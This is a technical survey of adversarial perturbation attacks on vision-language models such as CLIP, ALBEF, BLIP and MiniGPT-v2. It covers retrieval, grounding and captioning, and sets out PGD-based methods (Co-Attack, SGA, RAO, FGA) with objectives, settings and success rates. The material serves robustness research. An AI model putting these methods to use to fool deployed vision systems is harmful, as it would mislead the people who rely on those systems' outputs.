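# Adversarial attacks on visual grounding and image captioning, compared with image-text retrieval

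## The three tasks and what an adversarial attack on them is

A vision-language model is a neural network that relates images to text. An adversarial attack on such a model is a small, deliberate change to the image or the text that makes the output wrong, even though a person would hardly notice the change or would still give the same answer. Research on these attacks deals mainly with three tasks. Image-text retrieval ranks a gallery of captions or images by how well they match a given image or caption, respectively. Visual grounding locates the object that a phrase describes in an image. Image captioning produces a sentence about an image. Researchers usually test attacks on retrieval, and they often develop an attack on that task and then try the altered images on the other two.

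### One photograph, three tasks

A photograph might show a man in a red hat throwing a ball to a dog in a park while a man without a hat watches from a bench.

In retrieval, the query is a photograph, and the model ranks a gallery of captions by how well they match it. The gallery might be the 5,000 captions for the 1,000 test photographs of Flickr30K, a standard dataset. The answer is right if one of the photograph's own captions, say "A man in a red hat throws a ball to a dog", comes first. R@1 is the share of queries with a correct match in first place. The task can also be reversed, with a caption as the query and the photographs as the gallery.

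Grounding takes the photograph and a referring expression, which is a phrase meant to pick out one object, such as "the man in the red hat", and outputs a rectangular box. The box's score is its intersection over union (IoU), the area it shares with a human annotator's box divided by the total area the two cover. An IoU of at least 0.5 counts as correct. Suppose the annotator's box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high. A predicted box of the same size that is 30 pixels too far to the right shares 14,000 pixels with it, out of the 26,000 that the two cover, so the IoU is 0.54 and the answer is correct. If the box is 40 pixels too far to the right, the IoU is 0.43 and the answer is wrong.

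Captioning takes only the photograph as input and returns a sentence. Many sentences could correctly describe the same photograph, so researchers compare the output with several human reference captions, using scores such as BLEU-4, METEOR, ROUGE-L, CIDEr and SPICE. A caption that partly matches the references gets a partial score, and no threshold separates a right caption from a wrong one. An attacker can tamper only with the image, whereas retrieval and grounding also take text as input.

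### The models

The simplest design is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One encoder turns the image x into a vector f(x), a second turns the text t into a vector g(t) of the same length, and the match between them is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

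s(x, t) = f(x) · g(t) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖g(t)‖)

For each batch of N image-text pairs, CLIP's training raises the similarity s of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. This is enough for retrieval, since sorting the gallery by s gives the ranking. CLIP has no component that outputs a box for grounding or a sentence for captioning.

*Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduces ALBEF, which adds a fusion module on top of two such encoders. The module uses cross-attention to update each word's representation with information from the image patches most relevant to it, then outputs the probability that the image and text match. Retrieval first uses cosine similarity to pick a shortlist of, say, 128 candidates, then ranks them by this probability. TCL has the same architecture but different training objectives. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues,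 2023) calls ALBEF and TCL "fused" models and CLIP an "aligned" one.

ALBEF can also do grounding indirectly, without training on bounding boxes. A separate object detector proposes candidate boxes, and Grad-CAM uses gradients to map which parts of the image raise the matching score for the phrase. That heat map is then used to rank the candidates. On the validation split of RefCOCO+, a grounding dataset, ALBEF gets 58.46% of expressions right, compared with 75.90% for UNITER, an older model fine-tuned with annotated boxes. Attack papers keep using ALBEF as a target even though it is a fairly weak grounding system before any attack.

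Captioning needs a decoder, a module that produces text one token at a time. BLIP (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) pairs a single image encoder with three text modules: one for cosine similarity, one for the matching score and one that generates the caption. The last two use the image features through cross-attention, and the text encoder and decoder share all their weights except those in the self-attention layers. OFA (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) turns every task into text generation and changes only the instruction. "What does the image describe?" produces a caption, a question about which region a text describes produces four location tokens for the corner coordinates of a box, rounded to whole numbers, and a question about whether the image fits a text produces "Yes" or "No".

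Multimodal large language models have a similar structure on a larger scale. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, simplify them to an encoder for each type of input, a fusion step and a decoder. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), BLIP-2 connects an image encoder and a language model while keeping both frozen, meaning that their weights do not change.

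| Model | Retrieval | Grounding | Captioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | cosine similarity | no box output | no text output |
| ALBEF | cosine shortlist, then matching score | heat map ranks ready-made boxes | no caption decoder |
| BLIP | cosine similarity and matching score | no box output | decoder |
| OFA | "Yes" or "No" for one pair | four location tokens | decoder |

In every row, the pixels first pass through an image encoder. That is the main reason to expect an attack on one task to damage the others. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) make this argument explicitly in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, where they point out that the tasks often reuse the same pre-trained backbone. How much the tasks share varies, though. ALBEF and BLIP use the same type of vision transformer, but their developers trained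 the two separately, so the weights differ. Even two copies of ALBEF end up with different weights once one is fine-tuned for retrieval and the other for grounding.

### How an attack works

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes an adversarial example as an input that is very close to a correctly classified one but that the model misclassifies. The equivalent errors in the three tasks are ranking a wrong caption first in image-text retrieval, drawing a box around the wrong object in visual grounding, and describing something that is not in the image in captioning.

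The perturbation budget ε specifies what "very close" means for an image. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, and a budget of 2/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most two levels. Each change is small, but the attacker may change all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 image at once. For text, the usual limit is one replaced word. An untargeted attack only has to make the output wrong, while a targeted attack has to produce an output the attacker chose beforehand.

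The standard way to find the change is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, and L is a loss that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For an attack on retrieval, L can be the negative of the cosine similarity between the photograph and its true caption. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to increase L, and how strongly L responds. The sign function keeps only the direction, and α sets the step size. The projection Π pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original image or out of the valid brightness range.

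Lu and colleagues use ε = 2/255, α = 0.5/255 and ten steps, and many later papers copy these settings. For example, if one pixel in the man's hat has a red value of 200, the attack can change it to anything from 198 to 202. Suppose the gradient for this value is 0.03 in step one. Because the gradient is positive, the value rises by half a level to 200.5. In step two the gradient is only 0.0004, but it is still positive, so the value rises by the same amount to 201. Both results are within the allowed range, so the projection doesn't change them. Two more steps in the same direction would raise the value to 202. A fifth would raise it to 202.5, which the projection would set back to 202. The fast gradient sign method, an older one-step attack, would have moved the value from 200 to 202 at once, without recomputing the gradient along the way.

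To test how close PGD comes to the worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses lay close together, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better on the same loss. Their evidence comes from classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs. The choice of loss is much more open for vision-language models, so a PGD success rate on these models is better read as a lower bound on what an attack could achieve.

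Attacks are usually summarized by the attack success rate, which is the share of the model's correct outputs that become wrong under attack. For retrieval, Yu and colleagues count a success when the correct match ranks first for the clean input but not for the attacked one. ALBEF ranks a correct caption first for 959 of the 1,000 Flickr30K test photographs, an R@1 of 95.9%. If an attack succeeds on 700 of those 959, the success rate is 73.0% and R@1 drops to 25.9%, assuming the other 41 photographs stay wrong.

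An attack's success depends heavily on what the attacker can access. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses gradients from the target model itself. In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts the image using gradients from a surrogate, a different model whose weights are available, and then gives it to the target. When Lu and colleagues ran plain PGD on the images using ALBEF's gradients, it succeeded on 52.45% of image-to-text queries against ALBEF but only 3.06% against TCL, which has the same architecture. Yu and colleagues report 92.21% and 24.47% for the same models and dataset, with a budget of 8/255. That budget is four times larger, which is the obvious explanation for the higher rates, although the two groups' code may also differ in other ways. Success rates are hard to interpret without knowing the budget and the surrogate.

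### The datasets, and the question they leave open

Flickr30K has 31,783 photographs with five captions each and is used mostly for retrieval. MSCOCO has 123,287 photographs with about five captions each and is used for both retrieval and captioning. The three grounding datasets take their images from MSCOCO, and *Referring Expression Comprehension* (Qiao, Deng and Wu, 2020) describes how each was made. RefCOCO has 142,209 expressions from a two-player game in which one player described an object and the other had to click on it. RefCOCO+ has 141,564 expressions from the same game with location words forbidden, so "the man in the red hat" is allowed but "the man on the left" is not. Generated examples in *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* (2016) reflect this difference, with "bottom left donut" for RefCOCO and "shorter giraffe" for RefCOCO+. RefCOCOg has 104,560 expressions that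 people wrote outside any game, and they average 8.43 words, compared with 3.61 in RefCOCO. RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ each have two test sets. Test A has images with several people, and test B has images with several objects of other kinds.

Some MSCOCO photographs have both captions and referring expressions, so a single altered photograph could be used for all three tasks, but most published experiments don't do this. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built its attack on a retrieval version of ALBEF with the 2/255 budget. The attack turned 74.71% of TCL's correct image-to-text answers on Flickr30K into wrong ones. It also lowered the validation accuracy of the grounding version of ALBEF on RefCOCO+ from 58.46% to 42.42%, and BLIP's CIDEr score on MSCOCO from 133.02 to 104.58.

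The target model, dataset and unit of measurement all change from one result to the next, so these results don't establish that retrieval is more fragile than the other two tasks. The retrieval attack also replaces a word in the text. In a separate test by Shen and colleagues, with CLIP as the surrogate and TCL as the target, leaving out the text change cut the image-to-text success rate from 33.83% to 13.91%. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports that attacks built for retrieval work notably less well on grounding and captioning, and attributes this to differences in data, architecture and training objective. Any one of these could produce the gap. It remains unclear whether a model that is easy to fool in retrieval fails just as badly at grounding or captioning, and whether the measurements made so far could show this.

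## How attacks break image-text retrieval

An attack on retrieval only has to change the order of a ranked list. How hard that is depends on how close the top scores are and how many other correct answers the list contains.

### From similarity to rank

Encoding Flickr30K's 1,000 test photographs and 5,000 captions takes 6,000 encoder runs, and comparing all five million pairs by cosine similarity then takes little computation. CLIP ranks by cosine similarity alone. The fusion module in ALBEF and TCL has to process each pair separately, so these models use it only to re-rank a shortlist. A shortlist of 128 captions per photograph requires 128,000 fusion runs instead of five million. Limiting re-ranking to a shortlist probably reduces accuracy only slightly. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions for Visually Grounded Understanding* (2026) reports that, for a different model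 with a similar two-stage search, re-ranking only the top 16 candidates was almost as accurate as scoring every candidate in full.

Suppose CLIP gives the photograph of the man in the red hat a similarity of 0.31 with its own caption and 0.30 with the nearest rival, "A man in a cap plays fetch with his dog". If an attack lowers the correct caption's score to 0.29, the rival ranks first and the answer counts as wrong. Raising the rival's score to 0.32 would have the same effect. In either case, the correct caption may still rank second out of 5,000, and anyone reading the top ten results would find it.

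In ALBEF, swapping these two captions in the cosine ranking does not by itself change the result, because both stay on the shortlist and the fusion module decides between them. The attack has to push the right caption off the shortlist or lower its matching score. Li and colleagues also focused the module's training on telling the right caption from wrong ones that are easily confused with it. For each image, they sampled a wrong caption from the same batch, favoring those with a high cosine similarity to the image.

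Each photograph also has five valid captions. Suppose they score 0.31, 0.305, 0.29, 0.28 and 0.27. An attack that lowers only the first, to 0.20, fails because 0.305 is still higher than the rival's 0.30. In text-to-image retrieval, each caption has only one correct photograph, so pushing that one score below the rival's is enough. This is probably one reason attacks usually succeed more often on text-to-image than on image-to-text retrieval.

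A bigger gallery helps the attacker because it is more likely to contain a wrong match that scores nearly as high as the correct one. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On Success and Simplicity*, ran the same attacks on Flickr30K and on an MSCOCO gallery five times as large, with 5,000 photographs and 25,000 captions. One attack, built on ALBEF, succeeded against CLIP on 32.39% of image-to-text queries on Flickr30K and 58.11% on MSCOCO. The two datasets differ in more than size, so gallery size may explain only part of that gap.

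### Separate attacks and Co-Attack

The simplest approach attacks the image and the text independently. For the image, PGD moves the vector f(x′) of the altered photograph away from the original f(x), without using any caption. For the text, most papers use BERT-Attack, which masks each word of the caption in turn to find the one whose absence changes the text vector most. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, then generates candidate replacements, typically ten, and the attack keeps the most damaging one.

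Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022) tested these attacks in the white-box setting in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*. On CLIP with a vision transformer as its image encoder (CLIP ViT), the text attack alone succeeded on 19.60% of image-to-text queries, the image attack alone on 56.20% and both together on 64.00%. They noticed that the two attacks can work against each other, an effect they call "1+1<1". A photograph and its caption start close together in CLIP's vector space, so if both attacks move their vectors in the same direction, the two stay close and CLIP still matches them.

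Their answer is Collaborative Multimodal Adversarial Attack, or Co-Attack. It changes the caption first, because words are discrete and harder to optimize, and then holds the altered caption t′ fixed while it searches for an image that maximizes

D(f(x′), f(x)) + 3 · D(f(x′), g(t′))

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The first term moves the image away from its starting point, and the second moves it away from the altered caption. On ALBEF, the attack can do the same with the joint vector that the fusion module outputs. Co-Attack raised the success rate from 64.00% to 73.80% on CLIP ViT and from 65.70% to 70.60% on ALBEF.

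Co-Attack's advantage disappeared when Lu and colleagues tested the altered inputs on other models. Co-Attack built on ALBEF succeeded on 15.21% of image-to-text queries against TCL and 23.60% against CLIP ViT. The uncoordinated pair of attacks succeeded more often, at 17.60% and 31.17%. Coordinating the two changes on a single image-text pair seems to have made them specific to ALBEF's vector space.

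White-box figures for Co-Attack also vary a good deal between papers. For ALBEF on Flickr30K, with a budget of 2/255 and one replaced word, Zhang and colleagues report 70.60%, Lu and colleagues 77.16%, Ren and colleagues 69.86% and Shen and colleagues 80.24%. A difference of a few points between white-box results from different papers therefore means very little.

### Set-level Guidance Attack

Lu and colleagues traced much of the poor transfer to the four captions that Co-Attack ignores. They took the Co-Attack images that no longer matched any of their captions on ALBEF and tried them on TCL. There, 50.50% matched one of the ignored captions after all. Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA) therefore uses all five captions, together with several sizes of the image, in three steps:

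1. Replace one word in each caption tᵢ so that the new caption tᵢ′ has as little similarity as possible to the clean photograph.
2. Use PGD to find an altered photograph x′ that is far from all five altered captions at five sizes, from half to one and a half times the original.
3. Go back to the clean captions and replace one word in each again, this time to minimize the similarity to x′.

The second step maximizes −Σᵢ Σᵣ s(x′ᵣ, tᵢ′), where x′ᵣ is the altered image resized by the factor r. Resizing is meant to find a pattern that works at many sizes, since such a pattern is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one encoder. It mattered more than the extra captions. When attacks were transferred from ALBEF to TCL, using five sizes instead of only the original raised the success rate from 34.04% to 45.94%. Using two captions instead of one raised it from 40.04% to 45.52%, and further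 captions added almost nothing.

With a budget of 2/255 and one replaced word, SGA built on ALBEF succeeded on 97.24% of Flickr30K's image-to-text queries against ALBEF itself, 45.42% against TCL and 33.38% against CLIP ViT. Reruns by Ren and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues all produced results within one percentage point of these figures. Newer attacks outperform SGA by a wide margin, but it remains a standard baseline.

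When SGA's attacks transfer to CLIP ViT, they usually push the correct captions down only a few places. They keep every correct caption out of first place in 33.38% of cases, but out of the top ten in only 9.04%. SGA pushes captions much further down the list on ALBEF, the surrogate, where the corresponding rates are 97.24% and 92.30%.

The third step of SGA may do more harm than good. Ren and colleagues ran SGA on ALBEF with and without it. The step pushed the altered images and captions further apart on ALBEF, lowering their average similarity from −0.083 to −0.093, but it also lowered the attack's success rate against CLIP ViT from 35.71% to 32.39%. The step made the attack overfit to ALBEF, the surrogate. Yu and colleagues address this by correcting the attack for biases specific to the surrogate.

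Ren and colleagues' own attack, SimVLA, leaves out the third step. It chooses the word to replace by comparing the masked captions with the photograph, whereas BERT-Attack compares them with the original caption. Before attacking the image, SimVLA deletes the word least relevant to the photograph from each altered caption. Built on ALBEF with a budget of 2/255, it succeeded on 63.65% of queries against TCL and 52.52% against CLIP ViT. In the same paper, SGA, an older method, reached only 46.99% against CLIP ViT with eight times the budget (16/255).

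### Reorienting Adversarial Optimization

Among these attacks, Reorienting Adversarial Optimization (RAO), by Shen and colleagues, has the strongest published results at 2/255. It succeeded on 74.71% of image-to-text queries when transferred from ALBEF to TCL, and on 62.33% from ALBEF to CLIP ViT.

Like SGA, RAO alters the captions before the image. It tries replacements at every position in the caption, because the most important word isn't always the one whose replacement does the most damage. It scores each candidate caption against the whole photograph and against five overlapping crops, and keeps the one with the lowest combined similarity. For the image, it then maximizes

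J(x′) = −Σᵢ s(x′, tᵢ) − Σᵢ s(x′, tᵢ′) + Σⱼ s(x′, tⱼ′)

averaged over random crops, shifts, noise and resizing. The first two sums run over the photograph's own captions, original and altered, and the third over altered captions of other photographs. In the example with 0.31 and 0.30, RAO pushes the first number down and the second up at the same time.

RAO's gradient search replaces the single update of ordinary PGD. At each of ten steps, the algorithm:

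1. computes the gradient at the current image and stores it with the earlier ones;
2. mixes the stored gradients into ten trial directions, using random weights that add up to one;
3. takes a small step in each direction and keeps the trial images for which J is higher than for the clean photograph;
4. computes a fresh gradient at the current image and at every trial image it kept, adds up the resulting moves and clips the total to the budget.

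Half of the mixes use only positive weights, and the other half may include negative ones. Suppose the stored gradients for one pixel value are 0.03 and −0.01. Positive weights can only give a value between these two. Weights of −0.5 and 1.5 give −0.03, a stronger downward push than either gradient gives. This is meant to keep the search from following one path that happens to suit the surrogate.

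The fourth step can combine up to eleven moves of half a brightness level each. The total of 5.5 levels exceeds the permitted range of four, so a pixel value can jump from one end of its range to the other in a single step. The filter in the third step looks weak because it compares each trial image with the clean photograph, and after a few steps almost any trial image should pass. Shen and colleagues also offer a proof that the search reduces interactions between pixel changes, which earlier work had linked to poor transfer. The proof covers only a simplified version of the algorithm, without the sign function, the clipping or the selection of candidates.

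The table compares the attacks on image-to-text retrieval on Flickr30K, with ALBEF as the surrogate. Attacks that alter the image use a perturbation budget of 2/255, and attacks that alter the text replace one word.

| Attack | On ALBEF itself | On TCL | On CLIP ViT | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, image only | 52.45% | 3.06% | 8.96% | Lu and colleagues |
| BERT-Attack, text only | 11.57% | 12.64% | 29.33% | Lu and colleagues |
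| Both, separately | 65.69% | 17.60% | 31.17% | Lu and colleagues |
| Co-Attack | 77.16% | 15.21% | 23.60% | Lu and colleagues |
| SGA | 97.24% | 45.42% | 33.38% | Lu and colleagues |
| SimVLA | 94.79% | 63.65% | 52.52% | Ren and colleagues |
| RAO | 99.69% | 74.71% | 62.33% | Shen and colleagues |

In Shen and colleagues' tests, the closest competitor from ALBEF to TCL was the attack from *HQA-VLAttack* (2026), which reached 73.02%. *Transform to Transfer* reports higher figures at a larger budget of 8/255, with 99.89% from ALBEF to TCL and 92.27% from ALBEF to CLIP ViT. Its attack also pushed the correct captions out of CLIP ViT's top ten for 78.66% of queries. Because its budget is four times RAO's, these figures don't show which of the two attacks is stronger.

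### How much of the damage comes from the text

The first two attacks in the table have very different results when applied to another model. Lu and colleagues' results for a second surrogate, CLIP ViT, show the same pattern.

| Built on | Tested on | Image only, image-to-text | Text only, image-to-text | Text only, text-to-image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | ALBEF | 52.45% | 11.57% | 27.46% |
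| ALBEF | TCL | 3.06% | 12.64% | 28.07% |
| ALBEF | CLIP ViT | 8.96% | 29.33% | 43.17% |
| CLIP ViT | CLIP ViT | 70.92% | 28.34% | 39.08% |
| CLIP ViT | ALBEF | 2.50% | 9.59% | 22.64% |
| CLIP ViT | TCL | 4.85% | 11.80% | 25.07% |

The image attack is powerful against its own surrogate but has almost no effect on other models. The text attack is weaker, but its effect hardly depends on the surrogate. Word replacements chosen using ALBEF even did slightly more damage to CLIP ViT than those chosen using CLIP ViT itself. SGA's 33.38% against CLIP ViT is therefore only about four points above the 29.33% achieved by replacing one word per caption.

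When Shen and colleagues transferred RAO from CLIP ViT to TCL, its image-to-text success rate was 33.83% with both the image and text changed, 13.91% with only the image changed and 20.13% with only the text changed. For text-to-image queries, the rates were 53.00%, 18.71% and 40.38%, respectively. The text change alone was more effective than the image change alone in both directions, especially when the altered caption was the query. Within the image attack, the random crops, shifts and other transformations contributed more for this pair of models than the gradient search that gives RAO its name. Removing the search lowered the image-to-text rate from 13.91% to 11.59%, and removing the transformations as well lowered it to 5.27%.

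Text attacks can change what a caption means when they replace a word. In examples from *Transform to Transfer*, "snowmobile riders" became "bike riders" and a woman's pink dress became turquoise. A model that no longer matches the turquoise dress with the photograph is arguably right, but this counts as a model failure in the success rate. Ren and colleagues note that earlier attacks limited the number of replaced words but not their meaning. RAO restricts meaning by drawing most replacements from a list of words with related meanings, though its similarity threshold of 0.4 is fairly loose.

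Another experiment by Ren and colleagues suggests that much of the damage from replacing a word comes from losing the original, and that the choice of replacement often matters little. They gave a defender the exact position of every replaced word in SGA's captions and let the defender delete each one or overwrite it with a random string. SGA's success rate against CLIP ViT fell only from 32.39% to between 27.85% and 30.31%.

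An attacker may not be able to change both the image and the text. Someone who searches with a photograph, for example, controls that photograph but not the captions in the gallery. When Lu and colleagues let SGA alter only the images, the image-to-text success rate of attacks crafted on ALBEF dropped to 21.18% against TCL and 10.92% against CLIP ViT. These figures are more relevant for comparison with captioning, where the attacker has no text to change.

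### Why transfer works better in one direction

RAO succeeds about twice as often when it is built on ALBEF and used against CLIP ViT as when it is built on CLIP ViT and used against ALBEF. The full set of image-to-text rates from Shen and colleagues also covers CLIP CNN, a second version of CLIP whose image encoder is a convolutional network.

| Built on | CLIP ViT | CLIP CNN | ALBEF | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
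| CLIP ViT | 100.00% | 83.52% | 32.01% | 33.83% |
| CLIP CNN | 68.96% | 100.00% | 25.23% | 26.34% |
| ALBEF | 62.33% | 67.18% | 99.69% | 74.71% |
| TCL | 61.84% | 66.41% | 69.13% | 100.00% |

Shen and colleagues suggest that the rates may vary so much between pairs of models because the models differ in architecture, training objectives and learned representations. But ALBEF and CLIP differ from each other by the same amount in both directions, so difference alone should make transfer weak both ways.

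The target model is part of the explanation, since changing a word disrupts CLIP more easily than ALBEF. Across all four surrogates in Lu and colleagues' tests, BERT-Attack succeeded on 27% to 30% of image-to-text queries against CLIP ViT and only 9% to 12% against ALBEF. ALBEF's fusion module could be the reason, because it re-ranks close candidates by processing the words and the image together, while CLIP relies on the cosine order alone. No experiment in these papers tests this by turning off the re-ranking.

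The choice of target can't fully explain the asymmetry, because ALBEF is not especially robust. Attacks built on TCL succeed against it 69.13% of the time, and in white-box tests Zhang and colleagues found no clear difference in robustness between ALBEF and CLIP ViT. ALBEF does withstand attacks built on CLIP fairly well. The asymmetry also remains when only the images are altered, with SGA succeeding on 10.92% of queries from ALBEF to CLIP ViT and 3.86% in the opposite direction. ALBEF and TCL may rely largely on image features that CLIP also uses, while CLIP relies on many others that they don't use. An attack on ALBEF would then disrupt features that CLIP uses, while an attack on CLIP could direct much of its perturbation at features that ALBEF doesn't use. This explanation would fit the table, but nobody has tested it directly.

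The two versions of CLIP show a smaller asymmetry, with 83.52% from the transformer to the convolutional network and 68.96% the other way. Lu and colleagues also found a higher figure from the transformer to the convolutional network with SGA, at 38.76% compared with 31.24%. They attribute the difference to vision transformers being more robust than convolutional networks, which earlier work on image classifiers had also found.

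Image size complicates the comparison between ALBEF and CLIP. ALBEF and TCL take images of 384 by 384 pixels in these tests, and CLIP takes 224 by 224. Lu and colleagues therefore shrank the images built on ALBEF before testing them on CLIP, and enlarged those built on CLIP before testing them on ALBEF. Shrinking and enlarging distort a fine pixel pattern in different ways, so some of the asymmetry could come from the resizing. Repeating the test with versions of ALBEF and CLIP that take the same image size would show how much of it does.

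## How attacks make visual grounding choose the wrong region

A visual grounding model outputs a location, and the usual test accepts boxes that are somewhat misplaced, so an attack has to move the box a long way or onto another object. In retrieval, by contrast, lowering one score by a few hundredths can put the wrong caption first. How an attack can move the box depends on how the grounding model produces it.

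### Two ways to produce a box

ALBEF uses a gradient heat map to rank boxes that a detector has already proposed. *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the heat map comes from the gradient of a matching score. This score is the inner product of a learned weight vector ω₁ and the vector m(x, t), which the fusion module produces by combining the photograph x and the phrase t. For "the man in the red hat", most of the heat should fall on that man, so that his box ranks above the one around the man on the bench.

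A perturbation enters ALBEF through the image encoder. It changes m(x, t), then the gradient, then the heat map. The list of boxes was fixed before the attack, so the attacker can make ALBEF pick a wrong box from the list but can't remove the right one.

Generative models have no such list. MiniGPT-v2, a multimodal large language model, writes the corner coordinates of a box as ordinary text, whereas OFA uses special location tokens. Both models predict each token from the image features, the phrase and the tokens already written. A perturbation changes the image features, which changes the probability of every token in the answer. An early wrong digit can also affect the digits after it, and the box can end up anywhere in the image.

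### How far off a box can be

Suppose the predicted box is the same size as the annotator's but lies to one side of it by a fraction s of its width. The two boxes share 1 − s of a box and together cover 1 + s, so

IoU = (1 − s) / (1 + s)

This equals 0.5 when s is one third, so a box shifted sideways by up to a third of its width still counts as correct. If the box is shifted by the same fraction sideways and vertically, the limit is about 18%. A box that contains the whole object can have up to twice the right area and still count as correct.

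At an IoU threshold of 0.5, an attack that shifted every perfect box sideways by a quarter of its width would leave accuracy at 100%. A box shifted by 40% would count as wrong, just like a box around a different object. Stricter thresholds would reveal smaller shifts, since the sideways limit is one seventh of the width at 0.75 and one nineteenth at 0.9. The choice of threshold can also change how methods compare. *FORUM* (Sato, Sanda and colleagues, 2026) combined the boxes of three models on a set of difficult referring expressions, either by averaging coordinates or by keeping the one box that agreed best with the others. The two methods scored almost the same at 0.5 (70.2% and 69.8%), but at 0.9 averaging scored 16.7% and keeping one box scored 37.2%.

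A model can also find the right object without a useful description. *Ref-Adv* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaced every expression with the words "the one" and asked Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a multimodal large language model, for a box. The model found the right object 35.1% of the time on RefCOCO, 39.4% on RefCOCO+ and 38.3% on RefCOCOg. So an attack that only made this model ignore the phrase completely would still leave more than a third of its answers correct.

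### Lowering ALBEF's matching score

Zheng and colleagues wrote an attack for ALBEF's grounding procedure. Their Feature Guidance Attack (FGA) uses PGD to push the fused vector m = m(x′, t) of the altered photograph x′ away from ω₁ and toward ω₀, the weight vector for "no match". It maximizes

L(x′) = −log[ exp(m · ω₁) / (exp(m · ω₀) + exp(m · ω₁)) ]

The table shows ALBEF's accuracy on RefCOCO+. Except for the patch, the image attacks use a budget of 2/255, and all but the one-step version take ten steps.

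| Attack | Validation | Test A (people) | Test B (other objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.44% | 65.91% | 46.25% |
| One replaced word | 49.17% | 54.05% | 39.27% |
| Image only, away from its clean features | 45.78% | 51.48% | 36.16% |
| Co-Attack, image and word | 36.61% | 39.87% | 30.21% |
| FGA, image only | 36.54% | 42.18% | 29.33% |
| FGA, image only, one step | 41.68% | 45.09% | 36.41% |
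| FGA, image and word | 34.11% | 38.16% | 28.86% |
| FGA, patch covering 2% of the image | 55.92% | 64.23% | 45.26% |

On the validation split, FGA does as much damage by changing only the image as Co-Attack does by changing the image and a word. A single step causes about three quarters of that damage.

But under FGA, ALBEF still grounds well over a third of the validation expressions correctly, even though the attacker has full access to the model. The budget seems large enough, since with the same budget Zheng and colleagues cut ALBEF's accuracy on visual entailment, the task of judging whether a photograph supports a sentence, from 79.91% to 5.66%. Entailment depends directly on the class scores that FGA attacks, whereas grounding depends on where the heat lies, and L contains nothing about location. If the matching score collapses but the man in the red hat still contributes more to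 it than anything else in the photograph, his box ranks first.

A more direct attack would reduce the heat inside the correct box and increase it inside a competing box. This would take more computation, because the heat map is itself computed from gradients and the attack would need gradients of those gradients. Zheng and colleagues didn't try it, so the 36.54% probably understates how far ALBEF's accuracy can fall.

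The patch result also fits this explanation. The attacker can change the pixels inside the patch without limit. The patch works as well as the full-image attack on entailment, at 5.23%, but it lowers ALBEF's grounding score by less than three points. In separate examples with a patch aimed at a chosen text, Zheng and colleagues show heat maps that concentrate on the patch whatever the phrase is. This concentration would often do little harm to the ranking of the proposed boxes if few of them contained the patch.

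### Changing the coordinates that MiniGPT-v2 writes

*Adversarial Robustness for Visual Grounding of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes the first attack on grounding in a multimodal large language model. The attack targeted the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-v2, now an old model, with full access to its weights. It ran PGD for 100 steps of 1/255 with a perturbation budget of 16/255, eight times that of FGA.

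Let f be the image encoder, tᵢ the i-th of N expressions for a photograph and bᵢ the text of its correct box. The log-probability that the model writes a box b is the sum over its tokens:

log p(b | x′, tᵢ) = Σⱼ log p(bʲ | b¹…bʲ⁻¹, x′, tᵢ)

Gao and colleagues defined four objectives:

- Image-embedding attack: maximize ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖², the squared distance between the features of the altered and the clean photograph.
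- Box-text attack: minimize log p(bᵢ | x′, tᵢ), which makes the correct coordinates less likely.
- Exclusive target: maximize log p(u | x′, tᵢ), where u is the same box for every expression.
- Permuted target: maximize log p(bₖ | x′, tᵢ) with k = (i + 1) mod N, so that each expression gets the next object's box.

In the park photograph, a successful exclusive attack would put the same box in the top left corner whether the user asked for the man in the red hat, the dog or the man on the bench. Under a successful permuted attack, asking for the man in the red hat would put the box around the dog, asking for the dog would put it around the man on the bench, and asking for the man on the bench would put it around the man in the red hat.

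The first two objectives are untargeted, and this is the accuracy they left:

| | RefCOCO validation | RefCOCO+ validation | RefCOCOg validation | Mean of all eight splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84.96% | 76.22% | 81.61% | 81.15% |
| Image-embedding attack | 29.58% | 21.86% | 19.28% | 23.24% |
| Box-text attack | 43.60% | 36.18% | 36.74% | 38.90% |

Gao and colleagues report the last mean as 33.90% in their text, but the eight results in their table average 38.90%, so the printed figure looks like a typo. With the table's average, the embedding attack leads by nearly 16 points instead of less than 11.

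On RefCOCO, the embedding attack lowered accuracy less for photographs of people (test A, from 89.39% to 35.60%) than for other photographs (test B, from 82.15% to 19.23%). Under FGA, ALBEF showed no such difference and lost a little over a third of its correct answers on both test sets of RefCOCO+.

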